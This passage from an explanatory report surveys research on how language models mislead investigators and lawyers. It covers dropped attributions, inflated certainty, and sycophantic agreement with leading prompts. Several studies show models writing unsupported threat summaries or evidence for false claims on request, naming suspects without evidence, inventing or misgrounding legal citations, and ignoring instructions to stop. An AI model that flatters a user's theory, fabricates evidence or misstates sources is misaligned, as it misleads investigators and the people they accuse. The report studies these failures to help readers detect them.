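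Most of the errors were interpretations that the documents did not support. The tools described an article as written for a general audience, or a filing as written for legal practitioners, when nothing in the text indicated either. They also turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, an error Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. Hedges such as "is seen as" did not fix this, because they still left out who held the view. In one of the most serious errors, ChatGPT supplied a motive, describing a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, though the document it cited contained no such claim.

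Most of the errors were not invented people or wrong numbers, so a reporter who checked only names and figures would have missed them. But the researchers' conclusion that models "don't invent facts" goes a little too far, since several of the hallucinations contained fabricated quotations.

Narrow questions also produced errors. One asked the tools to compare a Supreme Court ruling with a *Washington Post* article about the case. Both documents were in every sample, yet ChatGPT and Gemini made errors at every sample size. A comparison may invite interpretation even when the question specifies its sources.

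The rates are rough, because the study covered 40 answers on one topic and had one annotator. If all three tools were equally error-prone, NotebookLM would still have had two or fewer of the twelve faulty answers about 7 per cent of the time. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional. They credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower rate, but the three tools differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that citations were the cause.

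### How doubt disappears in rewriting

Models can also overstate evidence when they only have to restate it. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a story told by an assigned narrator. The two models that had not written an output then checked it for distortions. In both forms, the models often dropped attributions such as "police said" and stated the claim as fact, which the paper calls claim laundering. This was more common in summaries, so an investigator can't avoid it by asking for a short, factual summary.

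Stories were also six to seven times as likely as summaries to lose the person who did a harmful act, or the link between a cause and its effect. "The army burned the village" might become "the village burned", which is true but omits who did it. About two-thirds of the distortions that clearly changed a perpetrator's responsibility reduced it, so a rewritten account can understate a case as well as overstate it. Comparing claims with the source did not expose these changes. Of 562 stories that contradicted nothing in the original article, 34 per cent had such a distortion according to at least one judge. Both judges agreed on only 27 of the 562, or about 5 per cent, so the true rate is uncertain.

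Models can also easily lose words such as "may" and "suggests" when they paraphrase. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and a model's paraphrase that gave it as the cause. The researchers tested five models on single sentences, where there was little reason to change anything. Paraphrases of scientific findings changed the expressed certainty in 37.5 to 64 per cent of cases, and rewriting the findings as news raised this to as much as 75 per cent. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it.

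Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. The exact percentages depend on another model's judgement of which text sounded more certain, and human annotators agreed only weakly on that question. Evidence goes through similar rewriting when an interview note becomes a memo and the memo becomes a briefing. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that human writers also state about 30 per cent of scientific findings more strongly when they pass them on.

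Keeping the attribution may not be enough if a model then reasons from the statement. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how far new information moved models' probability estimates. Introducing the information with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 5.4 percentage points in the three original set-ups. Only one of these reductions reached five points, the smallest difference the researchers considered of interest. The hearsay wording also made models more likely to move their estimates in the opposite direction. The researchers neither tested nor ruled out the explanation that the models gave hearsay less weight.

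### Questions, suggestions and orders

How an investigator phrases a request can matter as much as what is in the file. Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations* (2026), a study of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is drawn from public material. They gave eight models an invented file on a fictional organisation called the CtrlZ Society. The file included social media posts, a Telegram broadcast, a domain registration and a news article. They told the models to separate facts from inferences, link claims to sources and avoid speculation.

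Many of the models still inferred that the group might be in Iceland, because it had registered its website through a company that the paper places there. When the researchers asked about possible mistakes, all the models acknowledged that this inference might be wrong.

Three later prompts put different amounts of pressure on the models. The first asked whether the group had links to foreign intelligence services or state-sponsored actors, and all eight models replied that there was no evidence of such links. The second told them that several analysts considered the group an emerging extremist organisation and asked them to confirm this. According to the paper's text, all eight disagreed, but its results table marks Mistral Large as "Partially" affected. The third told the models to write an intelligence-style summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat. Meta's model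 wrote that the group posed "a credible and increasingly imminent threat to state and corporate digital infrastructure". According to the text, most models refused, and it names four that complied, but the table also marks Grok as complying, which makes five of the eight.

These inconsistencies make the exact counts unreliable. The ratings are also coarse, mostly "high", "medium" or "low", and the paper gives no version for several of the models. Those it does identify, such as Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, were old by 2026. Comparing the first and third prompts is still informative, because the same file was available both times. Meta's model also got the top rating for tracing its evidence and for its investigation as a whole, so a model can write a good report for one prompt and a bad one for another.

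The next reader of a one-sided summary may never see the instruction that asked for it, and would then take the summary for an analyst's finding, though the evidence does not support it. This is a problem even if the models only did as they were told and the person who asked for the summary has no right to complain.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured the effect of wording on a much larger scale. They asked models about roughly 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, such as the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, and worded the query for each claim in five ways. The table shows how often three models, with reasoning switched on, disagreed with false claims.

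| Form of the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 84.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Mentions having heard it and asks for more | 79.2% | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| Treats it as established and asks for evidence | 76.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Asks for help with an article supporting it | 70.3% | 61.4% | 50.2% |
| Demands a report supporting it, with evidence | 58.8% | 63.3% | 29.6% |

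Gemini's accuracy on true claims rose from 80.3 to 91.4 per cent between the first form and the last. Its knowledge had not changed, so the wording must have pushed it towards agreement whether or not the claim was true. An investigator who asks for a report confirming a theory therefore learns less from the model's agreement than one who asks whether the theory is right.

The models did very badly on claims with mixed evidence, which are closer to what investigators usually face. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning gave a suitably neutral answer only 3.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the five forms. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 per cent but also made the models more likely to take a side.

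The researchers read 240 answers in which two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, had supported false claims. In 43 per cent, the models had selected favourable information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12 per cent contained invented evidence, almost always in response to the two kinds of writing request. Pressure to support a conclusion can therefore lead a model to invent evidence as well as overstate it. The tests covered general knowledge and mostly used questions written by a model, so the percentages may differ when a model works from a case file.

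### Why models go along with a suggestion

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In the form relevant here, defined in *Pander Score* (2026), a model shifts its support for a factual claim toward the user's apparent view by more than any new evidence justifies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also lists leaving out inconvenient caveats and matching the user's level of certainty, which a model can do without openly agreeing. A detective who writes "we know Pryce is behind this" might get an answer that never mentions the gaps in the evidence.

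Models can agree with a user's wrong belief even when the user gives no reasons and has no authority. In tests reported in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), they did so 63.7 per cent of the time on average when the user simply stated an opinion. Describing the user as a beginner or as an expert changed the rate for any one model by at most 4.4 percentage points. A model would therefore probably agree with junior and senior investigators about equally often.

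A model that supports a false claim may be sycophantic, or it may not know that the claim is false. Mathematics helps to separate the two, because a false theorem is indisputably false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 501 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of something plausible but untrue. GPT-5 went along with the false statement in 29 per cent of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a much weaker model, went along with more than half of the statements when the request presented them as true, but disproved the great majority when asked to do so.

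GPT-5 was still less likely to go along with a false statement when it could solve the original problem. On the problems that required a full proof, it went along with 21 per cent of the false statements when it could solve the original and 47 per cent when it could not. If the same holds for evidence, a suggested theory will influence a model most on files that are hard to interpret, which are also the ones where an investigator most wants help.

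A model's long reasoning can justify a user's suggestion instead of testing it. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined the sentences that moved a small reasoning model towards a user's wrong answer. In 41 per cent of them, the model constructed plausible but incorrect reasoning, and in another 22 per cent it treated the suggestion as a condition that the answer had to meet. An investigator who reads such reasoning could easily mistake it for independent support.

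Models do resist many false premises. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle the older test questions, and that challenging them takes subtler premises spread over several facts. This agrees with the legal research tools' success in correcting crude errors. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that unreliable checking makes a model's answers to ordinary questions worse, so making it question every premise is not a complete solution.

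### Adopting a client's theory

Lawyers and investigators often begin with an account from someone who already has a theory. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle such accounts, using 461 Chinese and US court cases. Legal experts wrote two versions of each case, one as the client believed it and one as the court found it. One model played the client and answered from the client's version. The model under test could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. A panel of other models then compared the memo with both versions.

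GPT-5.5, which did best of the 26 models, scored 0.84 out of 1 for covering the facts but 0.58 for treating them correctly, for example by noting that the court had rejected a claim or that the client lacked proof. The gap was larger in a memo by Claude Opus 4.6 on a dispute over performance pay, which scored 0.95 for covering the facts and 1 for basing its claims on the consultation, but 0.1 for treating the facts correctly and 0 for resolving the legal issues. The model had adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus.

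Checking each sentence of that memo against the interview would have revealed nothing wrong. The error came from treating the interview as an account of what had happened rather than of what the client believed.

In another case, the client gave short, evasive answers about a photograph and an online report. Kimi-K2.6's memo treated the report as fabricated and the person in the photograph as identifiable, which strengthened the client's case. The memo should have recorded both points as unknown.

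Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy, but their evidence for the cause is indirect. They did not run the same cases with a client who had no theory, so some of the low scores may reflect weak legal reasoning. The model's performance also suffered less with clients who challenged it than with clients who deferred to it or said little, which suggests that missing information caused much of the problem.

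### From suspicion to a named suspect

The most direct test of accusations used questions that implied there was a suspect to find but did not suggest one. In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and generated the phone, bank, vehicle and court records that their activities would leave. Sixteen models had 20 minutes per task to search these records. In five of the tasks, the researchers asked who was responsible for a crime that had just happened, with questions such as "Who fired?", and requested a ranked list of people. Some simulated cases left too little evidence for an answer. The instructions encouraged models to abstain in those cases but did not identify them.

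No model found a perpetrator. Of the 80 attempts, 53 named only wrong people, 26 were abstentions and one produced no answer. Four GPT-6 models abstained on all five tasks, accounting for 20 of the 26 abstentions. They may have abstained partly out of general caution, since three of them also abstained on an easier task that most models solved. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

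The logs show that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 chose suspects in the shootings by selecting people whose phones seemed to have been nearby, then ranking them by gun ownership, criminal record and whether they had left the area afterwards. None of this showed that anyone had fired a gun. In the school shooting, the ranking favoured armed adults who had left, but the simulated attacker was a student who died at the scene. Both models named suspects even when their own notes recorded low confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol described its candidates as investigative leads but still submitted their names as answers.

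The models did much better at rejecting a false account that the records clearly contradicted. In one task, a caller reported an armed man breaking into a house, but no phone, including the caller's, had been near the house. Fifteen of the sixteen models identified the caller as the person behind the hoax, and the other abstained.

A task about a missing woman was harder. Her partner had reported that she left home and never arrived, and his phone had stayed at home while his car moved around the city. Claude Opus 5 treated the phone as support for his story and reported that the household's vehicles had not moved, although it had retrieved number-plate records showing that his car had. Its run used a flawed version of the task, in which the woman's abandoned phone kept making calls. GPT-6 Sol worked on the corrected version and named the partner because the plate records contradicted his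 story, but noted that the records did not show who had been driving.

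## Invented and misused legal authority

A finding that somebody broke the law needs a legal rule as well as facts. Even if the Aldermouth journalist proved that Helen Pryce had an undeclared interest in Tarn Freight, Pryce would have broken the law only if a rule required her to declare it. Lawyers call the source of such a rule an authority. It may be a statute, a regulation or an earlier court decision, since higher courts' decisions bind lower courts in countries such as Britain and the United States.

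An authority supports a legal conclusion only if it exists, says what the writer claims, and applies in the court concerned on the relevant date. A genuine council rule adopted in 2025 would not support a finding against Pryce, because she asked for the payment in June 2024. An American decision on a very similar case would not bind an English court.

### Five kinds of citation error

A US case citation has several parts, and any of them can be wrong. In "*Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, 995 F.2d 348", "995 F.2d 348" means that the decision begins on page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series. Lawyers usually add the page they rely on, and often a quotation or a summary of what the court decided. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors in real court filings into five types.

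| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | A plaintiff in Nevada who had no lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". |
| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a reference number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the passage is not on the cited page | A citation gives page 511 instead of 514 (the researchers made this one for a test). |
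| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". |
| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the point | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that plaintiffs must show the exact content and origin of a defamatory statement, which the decision does not discuss. |

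Looking up the reference exposes the first two types, as long as the database contains the case. Someone has to open the decision to find the others, and also has to understand it to find misrepresented content. The false quotation from *Chambers* is easy to believe because the decision does concern a court's inherent power to punish bad-faith conduct.

None of these errors proves that a language model wrote the text. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a 2009 filing, and their automatic checker found more than ten citation typos in appeal briefs that lawyers filed before 2022.

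The five types concern court decisions, but models also make mistakes about statutes. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) gives the example of a model citing Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles. It also lists errors of rank, such as using a local regulation to override a superior statute. Both sources can exist and both quotations can be exact, so a check for the five types could easily miss such an error. An investigator who treats an agency's internal guidance as law makes the same mistake.

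### How often models invent cases

In 2024, Dahl and colleagues tested public chatbots on questions about US federal court cases. They reported hallucination rates from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Some of their questions named a case and asked what the court had decided. A model drafting a brief can choose which cases to cite, so these rates do not show how often it would invent a case.

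Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which was once the default for free users. The prompts asked for legal documents similar to those in which courts had found hallucinated citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

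A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. For example, one citation paired the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the reference for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. About 25 per cent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o release, in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

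These rates exclude wrong pages, misquotations and misrepresented content, so the share of citations with some error must be at least as high and is probably higher. But the researchers modelled their prompts on filings that had gone wrong, so ordinary drafting might produce fewer invented cases. They tested only one company's models. The results contradict the idea that each new model will invent fewer cases, though they are consistent with improvement since 2023, because GPT-5.1 did far better than GPT-3.5.

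A model that cites more cases, as the newer models did, creates more work even if its error rate stays the same. Someone has to check every citation to find the false ones, and a longer list is more likely to contain one. If errors were independent, a draft with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one invented or misnamed case at GPT-4o's rate and a 74 per cent chance at GPT-5.1's. With 40 citations, the chance at GPT-4o's rate would rise to 39 per cent.

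The newer models' citations were also harder to check. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other sources, whereas the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case and know what it decided, but will have to look up an obscure one. If the search finds nothing, the case may still be real. CourtListener returned no result for 132 of the genuine citations in a test that Liu and colleagues built for automatic checkers. The next step is a commercial database, where a single query can cost up to $100. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal called the check "a simple search on CanLII".

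The obscurity of the cited cases doesn't explain why the rate rose after GPT-4o, because the GPT-4o models cited the least well-known cases and had the lowest rates. The experiment does not identify the cause.

It also ends with a model from late 2025. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether several newer models would notice that the right authority was missing. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion that cited a case, but left out that case's holding (what the court decided). The model had to choose one of five holdings or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

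Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the six text-generating models, but still chose a wrong holding in 37.8 per cent of those 1,670 questions. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did so in 85.6 per cent. When the correct holding was on the list, each model answered "none" less than 8 per cent of the time, so they were heavily biased towards picking a holding. All the holdings came from real cases, so a wrong choice would be misgrounding, not fabrication. Most of the models were small and cheap, and those with adjustable reasoning used the lowest setting above none. Larger models might well do better.

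### What a count of court cases can show

The best-known record of such errors in court is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions that he describes as judgement calls, and does not try to track every fake citation.

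Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. It was 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and by October Demir reported 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42 per cent), somebody had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. When the court and the opposing side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Asking a model to produce a source it has cited therefore does not verify that the source exists.

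Charlotin's database cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with language models. The number of filings with invented cases can rise even while the rate falls. If people used models for 10,000 filings in one year and 5 per cent contained invented cases, there would be 500 such filings. If they used better models for 100,000 filings the next year and the rate fell to 1 per cent, there would be 1,000.

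The database also misses many errors, because an error is included only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. In October 2026 the database held 939 matters from before 2026, over 200 more than it had listed at the end of December 2025. Most of the difference must be older decisions that he added later. The 42 per cent figure for real but unsuitable authorities is probably too low, since misgrounding is harder to notice than fabrication.

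Counts for Britain depend just as much on the method. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October by including suspected and disputed errors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The Bureau covered a shorter period and a smaller area, and also counted undisclosed uses of AI.

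Such collections also don't show who makes the most mistakes. About 64 per cent of Lee's entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, but he warns against reading this as a comparison of error rates. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90 per cent of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may rely on chatbots more, but they also have fewer people who can catch an error before the court sees it.

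### An invented case in a decision to prosecute

Most of these errors appear in arguments to a court. In October 2026 the High Court in London dealt with one made at an earlier stage, when a prosecutor was deciding whether a case should go ahead. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, had charged a boy over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. His solicitors asked for a review, and in April 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution.

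Her written record referred three times to *R v J*, a supposed 2024 Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that she compiled the record on 21 April, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision on 27 April, and the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October. The boy's lawyers could not check the citation until that disclosure, more than five months after the decision, and then discovered the error.

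The prosecutor explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 decision of the House of Lords. The boy's lawyers replied that this case did not contain the principles she had drawn from it either. If they were right, her correction replaced a fabrication with a real case that did not support her claims (misgrounding).

In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes their reasoning. The boy's barrister accepted that the real question was whether any of the principles in the record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. She also accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others.

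The judges did not explain how the false citation got into the record. *The Guardian* reported that it understood the source to be an AI-written answer in an internet search, and the CPS told the newspaper that the error came from online legal research. A language model is the likely origin. Earlier in 2026 the CPS had admitted citing AI-invented cases in an extradition appeal.

### Hallucination as a failure of warrant

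The High Court separated two questions that a citation check combines: whether the cited case exists and whether the legal claim is right. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of legal AI should ask something else, which is whether the authority offered for a claim actually entitles the writer to make it. They call this relation warrant and write it as

W(c, a, k)

Here c is a claim, a is the authority for it, and k is the legal context, including the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date, and has the status the writer gives it. The last condition fails if, for instance, a writer presents a judge's dissent as binding law. The test covers only claims that could change what a reader does, such as those about a deadline or a duty.

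In their main example, a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model answers "yes" and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and does set a 30-day appeal deadline, and the citation has no wrong name, page or quotation. The answer is still wrong for this person because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

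Refusing to answer would avoid the error but would not help the user. Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to give credit for a suitably limited answer, which in the example would be the 60-day rule and the reason it applies. If the user had not said who the other party was, the model should ask.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested the idea on a small set of 42 pairs of a claim and an authority, drawn from six prompts and three answers to each, all written by hand. They deliberately made the default answers cite real, relevant sources, so that these answers would pass a check for existence and relevance even where warrant failed. The test shows that the labels can separate warrant from existence and relevance, but not how often real systems fail on warrant alone. Taranukhin and Shwartz say that their case would be weaker if judging real systems by warrant rarely changed the results.

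*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) provides better evidence for one condition, the date. One of its questions comes from a 2014 Thai Supreme Court decision that a woman could not inherit her sister's old-age payment. The law at the time did not list siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model that reads the current text wrongly answers that she can inherit, even though it cites the correct section.

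In one study, 13 open-weight models received the correct sections of law for each case, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. Their answers were graded out of 10 by the standard of the Thai bar exam. When a law had been amended, using the current text instead of the earlier one lowered the average score by 0.25 points. The drop was 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule and zero where it had changed only the wording. Comparing the section numbers in the answer with those in the court's decision did not reveal the drop.

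This supports the claim that a correct citation can hide a legal error, although the average loss is modest. The problem could still come up often in investigations of past events, because 50.7 per cent of the 156,650 Thai decisions examined cited law that the legislature had since amended or repealed. Even when 33 current models could search the law in force on the day of each case, the best scored only 7.78 out of 10.

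Sources from the wrong court and overruled cases also often caused hallucinations in the commercial legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. The researchers found these errors by grading the answers by hand, without a new theory. Warrant may therefore be more a detailed checklist for what careful graders already do than a new thing to measure.

The harder objection is that a claim can be right even when it is unsupported. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin said that some lawyers still win despite hallucinated citations "because they were right on the merits". The High Court treated the Crown prosecutor's record in a similar way. These documents would fail a test of whether their claims are supported, but they might pass a test of legal accuracy.

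Which test is better depends on whether the reader can check the law without the citation. Two High Court judges could work out whether the prosecutor's principles were correct without relying on *R v J*. An editor or compliance manager who receives an investigator's draft usually can't, so the citation is their only reason to believe the legal claim. For them, an invented source for a real principle is still a serious defect, even if it later turns out to have done no harm.

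Another difficulty is the expert time required, which Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate at 125 to 250 hours for 250 test prompts. Lawyers will also disagree about some of the labels. Where the law is unsettled, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose recording the disagreement instead of forcing one answer. A writer can also be justified in claiming that the law should change, if the draft presents the claim as an argument and states the current law accurately.

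Checking a single finding takes much less work. To support the claim that Helen Pryce broke the council's rules, an investigator would need the text in force in June 2024, confirmation that it applied to procurement officers, and a definition of "interest" that covers a relative's company. A model could quote the current rule accurately without settling any of these points.

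## Which prompt instructions help, and by how much

The easiest way to reduce these errors is to change the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A user can tell the model in one sentence not to answer if it lacks evidence, but the effect varies widely. With such an instruction, GPT-4o-mini declined all 100 questions that it should have declined in one experiment, but none of the 30 that it should have declined in another.

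### Permission to write "not in the file"

To keep a model to the case file, a user has to tell it to use only the file and what to write when the file lacks the answer. These instructions target fabrications and details that the model recalls from training. They should work because post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and because putting "not in the file" in the prompt makes the model more likely to write it. An earlier technique from 2023, "according to" prompting, added a phrase such as "According to Wikipedia" to a question to make the model stay closer to that source.

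*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 50 questions each, with and without an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The instruction cut the hallucination rate from 38 to 0 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, from 30 to 0 for GPT-4o and from 50 to 6 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on four of the five kinds of question, with ten questions of each kind.

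| What the model received | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources that contradicted each other | Answered all 10 | Answered none |
| A text on the right topic that lacked the answer | Answered 3 | Answered none |
| No answer, and a demand for a confident one | Answered 5 | Answered none |
| A text that contained the answer | 10 right | 9 right, 1 refusal |

GPT-4o also refused one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the real rate of needless refusals could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The test counted abstaining as correct when sources contradicted each other, but an investigator would usually want both accounts and the name of whoever gave each.

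Hintsanen also gave the models 100 general questions with no documents and counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one. Without the instruction, all three models answered every question. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. Telling models they could say "I don't know" worked similarly well on Lu and colleagues' questions about invented people and companies.

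### When models ignore an instruction to stop

Legal argument was much harder. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a current dispute over trade secrets and two earlier cases. Each case was a list of standard facts, such as "agreed not to disclose". The models had to argue for the plaintiff by citing an earlier case that shared facts with the current one, then reply for the defendant, then rebut the reply. The first instruction, marked "IMPORTANT", was that if the cases had no facts in common, the models should say so and stop.

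Thirty sets of cases had no common facts, so the model should have stopped. The last column of the table comes from 30 other sets, where an argument was possible.

| Model | Stopped as instructed (out of 30) | Share of the cases' facts that its arguments mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 85% |
| QwQ-32B | 17 | 61% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7 | 73% |
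| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 42% |

Most of the arguments that the models should not have written used real facts from the cases, so checking each fact against the file would have found little wrong. In one of the exceptions, the DeepSeek model's reasoning included the instruction to stop if the cases had nothing in common, but the model then listed two facts as present in both.

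The last column shows that most models left out many of the facts they were given, though they rarely invented any when an argument was possible. GPT-4o-mini's arguments were about 97 per cent free of invented facts by the researchers' measure, but mentioned fewer than half of the facts provided. All the models had instructions to use those facts, so the test does not show whether such instructions make omissions more common.

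GPT-4o-mini declined every question Hintsanen asked it without documents, but it never stopped in this task. Several differences between the two tasks could explain this. Hintsanen's prompt had an empty space where the documents should have been, while this one required the model to compare lists of facts and detect that nothing matched. This prompt also required a three-part argument and included a complete example of one, but no example of stopping. Neither study varied these features separately.

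Making a finding in an investigation is more like the legal task than the empty prompt. The Aldermouth file contains plenty about Helen Pryce and Tarn Freight, and the model has to notice that none of it proves a conflict of interest. It may therefore help to add a separate step in which the model lists what the finding requires and looks for each item in the file. Newer models still need this. In Demir's October 2026 test, models often chose a wrong holding even though they could answer "none of these".

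### Warning that the question may be wrong

Telling a model to keep to the file does not help if the error is in the question, as in "When did Helen Pryce's brother join Tarn Freight?" The best evidence on such errors comes from medicine. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to six models, first with no guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. The caution cut errors "nearly in half", according to one of the senior researchers, quoted in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

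Medical Economics (2025), a trade magazine, reports that language models accepted an invented detail in 50 to 82.7 per cent of cases by default. A cautionary prompt reduced GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 per cent. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 and found a default rate of 65 per cent, which a single cautionary prompt reduced to 7.67 per cent. GPT-5 was more easily misled than GPT-4o without a warning, but apparently benefited more from one.

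These are large effects for one sentence, but every case contained an invented term, so the results do not show how often the caution would make a model doubt a genuine detail, such as a rare disease or an unusual company name.

Mount Sinai also led a later study of clinical decisions, in which reminders had a smaller effect. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that brief reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent across 20 models, and that 19 of the 20 improved. The study measured unsafe choices, not hallucinations, so it shows only that short reminders can change model behaviour in a related setting.

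### Quotations before conclusions

Another common instruction is to copy out the relevant passages before drawing any conclusion. It targets misgrounding and overreach. Once the model has copied the exact words, they should influence what it writes next, and it is less likely to drop a phrase such as "Tate said". The reader can also search the file for the copied words.

However, models do not always copy text accurately. *SEER* (2025) asked models to pick out the words in a text that expressed an emotion. With a basic extraction prompt, 12 to 16 per cent of the passages that three small models returned were not in the text, even ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. When the prompt asked models to highlight the words instead, the rate was at most 5 per cent, although some of this difference may come from the researchers'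 choice of models for each prompt.

A prompt cannot guarantee exact quotations because, as *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) notes, the result depends on how well the model follows instructions. Software can give a much stronger guarantee by restricting which tokens the model may pick inside a quotation, so that it can only reproduce a continuous passage from the source. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 98 to 100 per cent of quotations produced this way matched the source exactly, while an earlier method that left quoting to the model often misquoted it. A third method copied exact passages mainly to save time, but the passages often did not support the answer.

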